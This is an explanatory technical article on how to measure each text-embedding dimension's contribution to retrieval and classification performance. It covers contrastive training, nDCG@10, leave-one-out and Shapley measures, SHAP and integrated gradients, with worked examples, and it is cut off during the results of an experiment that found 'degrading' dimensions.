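# Measuring what each embedding dimension contributes to task performance, and why some dimensions lower it

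## Embeddings, the tasks built on them, and how the tasks are scored

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, computes for a text, image or other input. Search systems and classifiers use embeddings because computers can compare them quickly, and because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings even when they share no words. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or coordinate, and current text encoders produce embeddings with a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions.

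One can measure how much a single embedding dimension contributes to a search or classification task by deleting it and scoring the task with the remaining dimensions. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) did this for six text encoders in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* and found that many single deletions raised the score. How to interpret a higher score depends on how the encoder produces the embedding and what the score measures.

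### From a text to a vector

Most text encoders are Transformers, the neural-network design also used in current language models. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical family, Microsoft's E5. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its last layer produces one vector for each token. Averaging these vectors dimension by dimension gives a single vector, which has the same number of dimensions for a three-word query as for a long paragraph. The large version of E5 has 1,024 dimensions. Paraphrase-MiniLM, a small encoder, has 384, and E5-Mistral, built from a seven-billion-parameter language model, has 4,096, as do two newer encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The two newer encoders kept their high rankings when Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026),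 in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, re-ranked published results for French text clustering under fifteen scoring schemes.

The usual way to compare two embeddings q and d is the dot product, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Coordinate i adds exactly qᵢdᵢ to the dot product of embeddings q and d, and this amount may be negative. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. Many systems rescale every embedding to length one. *Unveiling DIME* (Campagnano, Mallia and Silvestri, 2025) notes that the dot product and the cosine are then equal. Deleting a coordinate makes them differ, because the shortened vectors no longer have length one and only the cosine rescales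 them.

### Contrastive training

A language model that has only been pretrained makes a poor encoder. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) reports that averaging the output vectors of BERT, a widely used Transformer, gave a score of 10.6 out of 100 on retrieval. Contriever, which starts from BERT and adds contrastive training, scored 41.9.

Contrastive training works on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its upvoted answer, or the title of a paper and its abstract. For E5, Wang and colleagues gathered about 1.3 billion such pairs from the web and kept the 270 million that passed a quality filter. Each training step takes a large batch of pairs. For a given query q, its own passage p is the positive example, and the passages from all the other pairs in the batch serve as negatives. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is for each query

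L = −log [ e^(cos(q, p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q, p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q, p′)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives p′, and τ, the temperature, is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to 0.01. The fraction in brackets approaches one, and the loss approaches zero, when the matching passage has a clearly higher cosine than everything else. So small a temperature makes the comparison strict. If the match has a cosine of 0.80 and some negative has 0.75, the two exponentials already stand at e⁵, or about 148, to one. Training can lower the loss by raising the cosine of the match or by lowering the cosines of the rest, so matching pairs move together and the others move apart. The batches for E5 held 32,768 pairs, which gave every query more than thirty thousand texts to move away from.

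A second stage usually follows, with smaller labelled datasets and "hard" negatives, which are passages that resemble an answer but are not one. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes these two stages as the general practice for text encoders.

### Why coordinate 417 has no assigned meaning

The contrastive loss uses only the cosines between embeddings, not their individual coordinates. Rotating all the embeddings together preserves every cosine, so the loss doesn't change. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, conclude that such training leaves embeddings under-specified. *CCAR* (2026) states as a proposition that if an encoder f minimises a loss that depends only on dot products, then so does Rf for any orthogonal matrix R, that is, any rotation or reflection.

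A two-dimensional example shows how rotation changes a single coordinate's contribution to similarity. Let two texts have embeddings q = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, all of it from the first coordinate. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). The coordinates now contribute about −0.1 and 0.7, so the dot product is still 0.6, but the first coordinate lowers it.

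The same thing happens between real training runs. Maystre and colleagues trained movie embeddings on successive six-month windows of ratings from the MovieLens recommendation site. Searching for similar movies failed when the query used one version's embeddings and the catalogue used another's, but it worked after they rotated one version onto the other. For models that embed images and texts in a common space, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, under conditions that include sufficiently varied data, two independently trained models with the same number of dimensions differ only by an orthogonal map. There is then no reason to expect coordinate 417 of one run to correspond to coordinate 417 of the next.

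The argument covers only one part of training, the loss. Wang and colleagues started E5 from the weights of existing language models and trained it with AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately. Neither the starting weights nor AdamW is invariant under rotation, so the axes of a finished encoder may differ from arbitrary directions in ways that the loss does not explain.

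### Two readouts

Using an embedding for a task requires a readout, which is a further rule or model that turns the embedding into an answer. In retrieval, the readout is a fixed formula. The system computes and stores the document vectors once, then computes a vector for each incoming query and ranks the documents by dot product or cosine. Every coordinate has the same weight in the sum, so a coordinate that tracks something irrelevant to the query, such as whether a text is formal or chatty, still contributes to the score.

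Classification uses a readout with weights of its own. Under the protocol of Muennighoff and colleagues, the encoder stays frozen and a logistic regression, the simplest standard classifier, trains on the embeddings of labelled examples for at most 100 iterations. With two classes it computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

for an embedding x and picks the class by the sign of z. Training sets the weights w, so it can shrink the weight of a useless coordinate towards zero or give a negative weight to one that points the wrong way. It does so imperfectly, because the labelled examples are finite and the iterations few. Wang and colleagues declined to use SentEval, an older test suite, on the ground that the results of its linear classifiers depend on the settings of the optimiser. Still, a trained classifier has had some chance to discount a bad coordinate before anybody deletes it, and a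 cosine has had none. One would on that account expect deletions to help more in retrieval than in classification.

### Scoring a ranked list

Retrieval benchmarks mostly use nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a document with a grade of 1 adds 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a score from 0 to 1.

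Take a query with three relevant documents, each of grade 1, which the system has placed at ranks 1, 3 and 6.

| Rank | Relevance | 1 / log₂(rank + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.631 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0.333 to 0.289 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.856. The ideal ordering puts the three documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG@10 is 1.856 / 2.131, or 0.87. Swapping the documents at ranks 2 and 3 would raise it to 0.93.

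The score depends only on the order of the documents. Deleting a coordinate changes nearly every similarity in the collection, but the score changes only if a relevant document moves within, into or out of the top ten.

### BEIR, NanoBEIR and MTEB

Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 retrieval datasets in *BEIR* to test how systems perform on data they were not trained on. The datasets cover nine kinds of task, from fact checking to finding duplicate questions. They chose nDCG@10 as the common measure because precision and recall ignore rank, and the rank-aware alternatives cannot handle graded relevance. The collections range from 3,633 to about 15 million documents, and the test sets range from 49 queries (Touché-2020, an argument-retrieval dataset) to 13,145.

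The relevance judgements in these sets are incomplete. Assessors read only a pool of candidate documents, and everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. For TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the pandemic, Thakur and colleagues filled in the missing judgements for the top ten results of the systems they tested. This raised the score of ANCE, a dense retriever, from 0.654 to 0.735. If deleting dimensions brings up a relevant document that nobody has judged, the change would therefore register as a loss.

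Testing every coordinate of an encoder takes hundreds or thousands of evaluations, which requires a lot of compute on the full BEIR benchmark. *NanoBEIR*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains reduced versions of 13 BEIR datasets, with about 650 queries in total. Each dataset has up to 10,000 documents and 50 queries, except Touché-2020, which has 49 queries. The swap in the worked example changes its own query's score by 0.06, which would move the average of a 50-query dataset by 0.0012 and the average over all 13 datasets by about 0.0001.

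Muennighoff and colleagues built a wider benchmark, MTEB, with 58 datasets in eight types of task, including clustering and rating sentence similarity. Its retrieval datasets come from BEIR. None of the 33 models they tested was best at everything. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expands the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and adds a new English selection of 41 tasks, which leaves out datasets that developers often fine-tune on. The "MTEB" score in Takeshita and colleagues' work on dimensions can mislead, because it is an average over only twelve English classification datasets and includes no retrieval.

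These averages hide large differences between datasets. On the BEIR datasets that Wang and colleagues used, the large E5 model averages 50.0 points, but its scores range from 20.1 on predicting citations between scientific papers to 88.2 on duplicate questions from Quora. Contriever has a lower average, 46.6, but scores higher than E5 on the fact-checking set FEVER, 75.8 to 65.0. Overlap between datasets also distorts the average. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found that three of the four French clustering datasets in MTEB rank models so similarly that they amount to one dataset, which a plain average counts three times. They also object that leaderboards average accuracies, clustering scores and nDCG values as if a point meant the same in each.

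Deleting a single coordinate changes scores so little that one dataset can determine whether the mean rises or falls. Suppose a deletion raises the score by 0.026 on one of the 13 NanoBEIR datasets and lowers it by 0.001 on each of the other twelve. The mean rises by about 0.001, so the coordinate appears harmful even though it helps on twelve of the 13 datasets.

### Principal component analysis and input attribution

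Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original coordinates with new ones computed from data. After subtracting the mean, it finds the direction along which a sample of embeddings varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on until there are as many directions as original coordinates. The new coordinates are uncorrelated over the sample. Keeping the first few hundred gives a shorter vector that preserves as much of the sample's variance as any linear projection of that size can. However, PCA ignores the task, and the directions of greatest variance may not be the ones that separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA on 20,000 sentences and compared embeddings halved by PCA with embeddings halved by deleting coordinates at random.

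Input attribution methods assign parts of a model's output to parts of its input. Some change the input and measure how the output changes. For example, deleting "not" from "the plot was not dull" should change a sentiment classifier's output much more than deleting "the". Other methods use gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each input number, which measure how fast the output changes as that number changes very slightly. Gradients take less compute, since one backward pass through the network yields all of them, whereas the first approach needs a new run for every part it tests. But gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and they need an output that varies smoothly, which a ranking score does not. nDCG@10 stays constant as the similarities shift and jumps when two documents trade places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Takeshita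 and colleagues used the first approach, treating the embedding's coordinates as the parts of the input and the benchmark score as the output.

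## Ways to measure one dimension's contribution

Deleting coordinates one at a time is one of many ways to measure what each contributes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. Three choices define each method: how to remove a part, what quantity to measure afterward, and how to turn the measurements into one number per part. Any combination is possible. Each choice matters for embeddings because a dimension that looks harmful under one combination can look useful or irrelevant under another.

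### The score of a subset

Let D be the set of all n dimensions of an embedding. For any subset S of D, let v(S) be the task score the readout reaches using only the dimensions in S. Then v(D) is the ordinary benchmark score, and v(∅) is the score with no information from the embedding. If the score is accuracy on two equally common classes, v(∅) is 0.5. In retrieval, a query with no coordinates has a dot product of zero with every document, so the ranking is arbitrary, and in a large collection its nDCG@10 is close to zero.

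*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) instead defines v(S) as the loss of a constant average prediction minus the loss of the model's prediction from S, so v(∅) is zero and larger values are better. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) uses the same convention. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the measures below, since they all consist of differences between values of v.

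How much a dimension adds to the score usually depends on which other dimensions are present, so a single number for its contribution has to summarise its effect across many subsets of the other dimensions. If it added the same amount to every subset, that amount would be its contribution.

### Leave-one-out, solo and Shapley

The leave-one-out effect of dimension i is v(D) − v(D∖{i}), the full score minus the score without i. It is negative if removing i raises the score. The solo score is v({i}) − v(∅), the gain from using i alone instead of no dimensions.

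The solo score has little meaning in retrieval. With one coordinate, the dot product is qᵢdᵢ, so all the queries in a benchmark can produce only two rankings, by descending dᵢ when qᵢ is positive and by ascending dᵢ when it is negative. Cosine similarity is even less informative because it can only be 1 or −1 for one-dimensional vectors. Solo scores make more sense in classification, where a classifier can learn a threshold on a single coordinate.

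The Shapley value uses all the subsets. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For dimension i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The same number comes out of a simpler recipe. Put the dimensions in a random order, add them one by one, and note how much the score changes when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders, and the first bracket in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

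Covert and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets the following conditions. The values add up to v(D) − v(∅). Two dimensions that always make equal contributions get equal values, and a dimension that never changes the score gets zero. If a dimension contributes at least as much to one score as to another in every subset, its value for the first is at least as large. Finally, the values are linear in v, so a dimension's value for an average over datasets is the average of its values for each dataset. Leave-one-out effects are also linear, so both measures can be calculated for each query and then averaged, and a dimension's effect can be positive on some queries and negative on others.

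| Measure | Evaluations for n dimensions | For n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 1,025 |
| Solo | n + 1 | 1,025 |
| Shapley, exact | 2ⁿ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Shapley, from 1,000 random orders | about 1,000 n | about 1 million |

The encoder only has to run once for all of these evaluations, because the embeddings can be stored and only the readout and scoring repeated. If each repetition took one second, measuring the leave-one-out effects of 1,024 dimensions would take about 17 minutes, and evaluating the 1,000 random orders would take about 12 days. Takeshita and colleagues analyzed only single removals because, they say, testing combinations would take too much computation.

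Using a sample of orders also adds error, separate from the error due to having few test queries. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard error requires four times as many samples. Their rule stops sampling when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values. If an embedding has a few strong dimensions and hundreds with values near zero, such a rule can stop before it is clear whether the weak dimensions' values are positive or negative.

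### A worked example with duplicates and noise

An example embedding has three dimensions, A, B and N, and is used for a task with two equally common classes. A follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.84 for one class and −0.84 for the other. B is an exact copy of A. N is noise unrelated to the class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.84. The readout adds up whatever coordinates it is given and picks the class by the sign of the sum. With no coordinates, it picks a class at random.

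| Dimensions in use | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| N | 0.50 |
| A, or B | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and N, or B and N | 0.74 |
| A, B and N | 0.78 |

Adding N to A moves some correct sums to the wrong side, and accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.74. When both copies are present, the signal counts twice, so N does less harm and accuracy is 0.78.

The leave-one-out effect of A is the full score minus the score of B and N together, or 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04. For N it is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02. The Shapley value of A is a weighted average of the changes in score when A is added to each subset of the other dimensions. Adding A to nothing raises the score by 0.30, and adding it to B and N together raises the score by 0.04, each with a weight of 1/3. Adding A to B alone raises the score by 0, and adding it to N alone raises the score by 0.24, each with a weight of 1/6. The total is 0.153. For N, the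 changes are 0 when added to nothing, −0.06 when added to either A or B alone, and −0.02 when added to both. With the same weights, they total −0.027.

| Measure | A | B | N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Solo | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley | 0.153 | 0.153 | −0.027 | 0.28 |

The embedding raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.78, and only the Shapley values add up to this gain of 0.28. The leave-one-out effects add up to about a fifth of it, because A and B carry the same signal and deleting either one leaves the other in place. Even the 0.04 drop from deleting one copy is due to the noise in N, which two copies outweigh better than one. Without N, each copy would have a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero, although deleting both would reduce accuracy to chance. Solo scores add up to more than the gain because they count the shared signal twice.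 They also put N at zero, since noise lowers accuracy only when there is a signal for it to disturb.

N's contribution is negative under both leave-one-out and Shapley, but the two measures can differ in sign. A dimension with a weak, noisy signal can raise the score in small subsets, where there is little other information, and lower it in the full set. Its Shapley value may then be positive while its leave-one-out effect is negative. So when a dimension is called "degrading" because removing it raises the score, the label describes only the effect of removing that one dimension from the complete embedding.

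Such interactions are also common outside embeddings. Brewster and Cluzel (2026), in *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters*, simulated networks of 5,000 on-off nodes and identified disturbances from the states of eight chosen nodes. They called nodes that respond to most disturbances "promiscuous" and those that respond to only a few "dormant". When every trial started from the same state, removing one dormant node from the full panel of eight lowered accuracy by 0.02. Removing one after a promiscuous node had already been removed lowered it by 0.06, and removing three dormant nodes lowered it by 0.20.

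Covert and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts the performance of models trained on subsets of the input features. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand subsets, trained a new model on each, and correlated the models' performance with the summed importance of the features each one used. The correlations for SAGE, their Shapley-based measure, were 0.96 to 0.99 on three datasets about bank marketing, bicycle hire and credit, 0.86 on a breast cancer dataset, and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Leave-one-out effects did about as well on bank marketing and bicycle hire, but their correlations were only 0.26 on credit, −0.04 on breast cancer and −0.45 on the digits. Solo scores came close to SAGE on all five datasets.

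Like an embedding, the digit images have hundreds of inputs that carry overlapping information. However, the leave-one-out test in this experiment involved training a new model for each missing pixel, and the changes were so small that Covert and colleagues call the resulting scores meaningless. Retrieval with a fixed cosine readout involves no training, so it avoids the noise from retraining, but the problem of duplicates remains.

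Shapley values can be a poor guide to which dimensions to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions fail to pick out the best subset. Suppose N in the three-dimension example is replaced with a coordinate C that is weaker than A but carries different information. C scores 0.60 alone and 0.85 with A, B or both. The Shapley values are then 0.142 for A, 0.142 for B and 0.067 for C. Keeping the two coordinates with the highest values means keeping the duplicates A and B, which together score 0.80, although A and C would score 0.85. The leave-one-out effect already gives the exact change in score from deleting a single coordinate from a finished embedding.

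### Exact values for 21 embedding parameters

One can compute Shapley values without sampling when there are few enough parts. Tran, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *On-device Content-based Recommendation with Single-shot Embedding Pruning* for a small recommender system, a model that predicts whether a user will click on an item. Such systems store one embedding for every possible category, such as a film genre or a user's region, and the resulting tables can take up terabytes. Tran and colleagues wanted to shrink the table by dropping its least valuable numbers. They object to ranking the numbers by leave-one-out effects because these measure what a number contributes to the complete table, rather than what it contributes alongside the numbers left after pruning.

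The researchers tested their method for estimating Shapley values on a toy dataset they built, with 40 samples and seven categories. Each category had an embedding of three numbers, giving 21 numbers and about 2.1 million subsets. They measured value by how much log loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, rose when numbers were removed, so a negative Shapley value marks a number that makes predictions worse on average. Of the 21 exact values, 19 were positive, the largest being 0.2586, and two were negative, −0.0073 and −0.0001. The exact computation took 3,849 seconds and the estimate took 20. The estimates differed from the exact values by 0.0021 on average and were negative for the same two numbers.

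So negative Shapley values do occur in a trained model, and they can't be errors from sampling orders, because no orders were sampled. However, the values are exact only for those 40 samples. On 40 others the signs might change, particularly that of −0.0001. Each value also covers less than a dimension in the sense used for text encoders. For example, Tran and colleagues scored the third number in the embedding of one particular category, not the third coordinate across all inputs.

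The estimate is fast partly because the loss is an average over samples. This linearity makes it possible to draw a new random order for each sample instead of running every order over the whole dataset. The same shortcut would work for nDCG@10, which is an average over queries.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing a dimension without removing it. Let F(x) be a number the readout computes from an embedding x, such as its similarity to a query. Multiplying the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ by xᵢ estimates how much F would decrease if coordinate i were set to zero.

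The gradient estimate is exact for a dot product, because the derivative of q · d with respect to dᵢ is qᵢ, and qᵢ times dᵢ is what coordinate i adds to the sum. It is also exact for the sum z inside a logistic regression, where coordinate i adds wᵢxᵢ. But the estimate can be far off where the output flattens out, as it does when logistic regression turns z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose one coordinate alone raises z from 0 to 6, and so raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.998. The slope at z = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, even though the coordinate contributed almost 0.5.

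Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoid this by following the slope all the way from a reference point, the baseline x′, to the actual embedding x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In practice, one averages the gradient with respect to coordinate i at a few dozen points along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The results for all coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the logistic example, with a baseline at z = 0, this method assigns the coordinate its full contribution of 0.498.

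The result depends on the baseline, which serves the same purpose as removal in the other methods. The zero vector is a natural choice for a dot product, and it again gives dimension i a contribution of qᵢdᵢ. Cosine similarity is undefined at the zero vector, but one could use the average embedding instead, which would credit each coordinate for its difference from the average.

So far F has been an output, but to measure performance one can differentiate the loss instead. This involves multiplying coordinate i of every embedding by a scaling factor mᵢ and taking the derivative of the average loss with respect to each factor, with all factors set to 1. A positive derivative means that increasing the factor slightly would raise the loss, which suggests the coordinate is harmful. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier pruning methods use gradients of this kind to approximate the effect of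 removing a parameter. Integrating the derivatives as all the factors move together from 0 to 1 would divide the whole change in loss among the coordinates, and some shares could be negative. Because nDCG@10 has no usable gradient, this approach has to use a smooth loss instead. However, a coordinate can lower the contrastive loss by separating documents far down the ranking and still disturb the order of the top ten.

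### Influence on the output is not contribution to the score

Much applied work on embedding dimensions uses SHAP, a family of methods that compute Shapley values for single predictions. For one input x, SHAP takes v(S) to be the model's expected output given only the coordinates in S. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a large SHAP value shows that a coordinate changed the prediction a lot, but not whether it made the prediction more accurate.

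To rank the coordinates over a whole dataset, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values, which cannot give a negative result. In the example with A, B and N, the output before taking the sign is the sum of the three coordinates, each of which has a mean of zero. If missing coordinates are drawn from their own distributions, each coordinate's SHAP value is the coordinate itself. The mean absolute values are 1.06 for A, 1.06 for B and 0.67 for N. The noise, N, therefore gets nearly two-thirds as much importance as A or B, although the classifier would do better without it. Averaging the signed values does not help, because SHAP values measure departures from the average and here they average to zero for all three coordinates.

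Covert and colleagues list mean absolute SHAP among the measures whose scores do not reflect gains in performance. They instead apply Shapley values to the loss of each prediction, which, unlike mean absolute SHAP, depends on the correct answer. To test this, they deliberately corrupted a model's inputs. When they shifted the month in the bank marketing data by one, accuracy fell and the month's SAGE value dropped substantially, which identified the month as the faulty input.

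Recent studies of embedding dimensions have mostly measured how they affect a model's outputs. In *SHAP-CAT*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) classify images of cancer tissue, each represented by a 512-dimensional embedding. They train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the embeddings, compute SHAP values for its predictions, and keep the 32 most important dimensions for each type of image. Their illustration of the method ranks dimensions by absolute attribution, and they note that positive and negative values both contribute to the output, so a dimension that systematically misled the forest could have made the top 32. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11% on three datasets, but the full method also adds a synthetic type of image, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of choosing dimensions.

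Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*, used mean absolute SHAP to rank the components of 64-dimensional satellite embeddings in twelve cities. One component, PC36, ranked first in all four of their slum density models and in two of their four slum detection models. In a separate test, they retrained the models on fewer principal components. Two tree-based detection models performed slightly better with 38 to 56 components than with all 64, and Hou and colleagues suggest that the last components add noise. If they are right, the embedding contains directions that hurt these models. Detecting this required removing components and measuring the score, because the SHAP ranking would show a harmful component only as more or less important.

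Output attributions are the right tool for other purposes, such as comparing which dimensions predictors use for different tasks. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors for 35 health-related tasks on embeddings of wearable sensor data. They computed SHAP values for each predictor and compared them between tasks. The predictors for weight and body mass index relied on similar dimensions, as one would expect, and so did those for sleep impairment and a perceived stress score. The SHAP values indicate which dimensions the predictors use, but not whether any of the predictors would perform better with fewer dimensions.

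### What it means to remove a dimension

The remaining choice is how to remove a dimension. One can delete the coordinate, set it to zero or to its mean, shuffle its values among the inputs, fill it in from the other coordinates, or train a new readout without it.

Deleting a dimension and setting it to zero give the same dot product, because both remove the term qᵢdᵢ from the sum. They also give the same cosine similarity if one recomputes the vector lengths afterwards. Replacing the dimension's value in every document with its mean adds the same amount to every dot product for a given query, so the documents rank as they would after deletion. With cosine similarity the ranking may differ, because the mean also contributes to the documents' lengths.

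The choice of replacement value matters more for a classifier with fixed weights. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 5 and a weight of 0.4. Setting it to zero lowers z by 2 on average and can flip many predictions, even if the coordinate carries no information about the classes. Setting it to its mean avoids the shift. Tran and colleagues found a similar difference when they pruned recommender tables. Their models multiply embeddings with one another, so a zero removes every interaction involving the missing number. With 95% of the table pruned, filling the gaps with zeros gave an AUC (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance) of 0.7699 on the KDD advertising dataset. Filling them with an average over related categories gave 0.7836, in a field where a difference of 0.001 counts as significant. On the Avazu dataset, zeros did very slightly better.

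Shuffling and retraining can completely change the conclusion about a dimension's contribution, as the example with A, B and N shows. Here the effect is again the score before removal minus the score after removal.

| Kind of removal | Effect for A | Effect for N |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, set to zero or set to the mean | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Shuffle among the inputs | 0.11 | 0 |
| Fill in from the other coordinates | 0 | −0.02 |
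| Train an ideal classifier with and without it | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling N replaces its noise with similar noise, so the test misses the harm N does to performance. Shuffling A lowers performance more than deleting it does, because the readout then adds in a signal from a different input. It also creates embeddings in which A and B differ, which never happens in the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) warn in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that attributions based on such impossible inputs can depend on the model's behavior outside its training data. Someone can even hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute by changing how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

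Filling in a missing coordinate from the others avoids impossible inputs. *Explaining by Removing* argues that averaging over the conditional distribution, meaning the values that are plausible given the remaining coordinates, is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. But if coordinate A can be recovered from coordinate B, removing A this way changes nothing. Taufiq and colleagues object that this approach can give two correlated features similar credit when the model depends on only one of them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the same objection to SAGE, which may give a high score to a feature the model never uses, even though removing that feature doesn't lower performance. The choice of method depends on what one wants to explain. Conditional filling measures the information in a coordinate, while shuffling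 or deleting the coordinate measures how much the model relies on it.

In the last row of the table, the classifier has as much training data as it needs. It learns to give N no weight and scores 0.80 with or without it, and removing one of the duplicates doesn't lower its score either. Covert and colleagues prove more generally, for two common losses, that no Shapley value can be negative if the readout makes the best possible use of its coordinates, since it can ignore any coordinate that doesn't help. A negative value therefore shows that the readout is not making the best use of a coordinate, which may still contain useful information.

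Takeshita and colleagues deleted dimensions from the embeddings. They considered setting them to zero instead, as studies of model weights usually do, but rejected this because dimensions differ in their typical values, so a zero might mean something different for each. The two methods give the same result in retrieval by cosine similarity. For classification, they trained a new logistic regression on the shortened embeddings, which can adapt to the missing dimension in a way that cosine similarity cannot.

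## The experiment that found degrading dimensions

Takeshita and colleagues had deleted half the dimensions of text embeddings at random, lost little performance, and wanted to know why. Three explanations from earlier research failed to account for it: that embeddings are concentrated in a narrow cone, that their dimensions are strongly correlated, and that a few dimensions with abnormal values determine performance. The dimensions left after a random deletion were evidently still useful, so the researchers measured what each one contributes with a "dimension attribution analysis", which computes a leave-one-out effect for every dimension of six encoders.

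### Encoders and datasets

All six encoders went through contrastive training after pretraining, but they differ greatly in size.

| Encoder | Parameters | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 17 million | 384 |
| MPNet (base) | 109 million | 768 |
| Contriever | 110 million | 768 |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 110 million | 768 |
| E5 (large) | 335 million | 1,024 |
| E5-Mistral | 7 billion | 4,096 |

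MPNet here means a general-purpose sentence encoder from the Sentence Transformers library. Sentence-T5 takes the encoder half of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and adds contrastive training. Three of the encoders have 768 dimensions, so vector length doesn't affect comparisons among them.

The retrieval tests used the 13 NanoBEIR datasets, scored by nDCG@10. The classification tests used twelve English datasets from MTEB. Three consist of Amazon reviews, and others contain film reviews, tweets, toxic comments and questions from bank customers. Four contain commands to voice assistants, so these commands make up a third of the classification average. The four come from two collections, MASSIVE and MTOP, which each supply one dataset with broad labels and one with narrower labels.

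### The procedure

For each encoder and each benchmark, the experiment runs as follows.

1. Score the full embeddings on every dataset in the benchmark and average the scores.
2. Delete one coordinate from every embedding, for queries and documents alike.
3. Score the shortened embeddings on the same datasets and average again.
4. Label the coordinate "degrading" if the average has gone up and "improving" if it has gone down. If the average is the same, count a tie.
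5. Put the coordinate back and repeat with the next one.

The six encoders have 7,808 dimensions in total, and each deletion is scored on 25 datasets, which makes about 195,000 dataset scores. Nearly 94,000 of those come from classification, where every deletion also requires training a new classifier. This workload is probably why the researchers used NanoBEIR here, although their random-deletion tests used the full BEIR datasets for five of the six encoders.

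A dimension counts as degrading if removing it raises the average at all, whether by 0.005 or by 0.00001, and the individual scores have no confidence intervals. In retrieval, the procedure has no randomness, so repeating it on the same embeddings would give the same labels. The uncertainty comes from the choice of queries and documents. In classification, part of a small change may also come from refitting the logistic regression.

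### How many dimensions are degrading

Every encoder has many degrading dimensions on both benchmarks. The shares range from 27% to 77%.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading on NanoBEIR | Degrading on MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 768 | 595 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
| Contriever | 768 | 498 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| E5 (large) | 1,024 | 308 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2,652 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |
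| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 117 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 768 | 204 (27%) | 277 (36%) |

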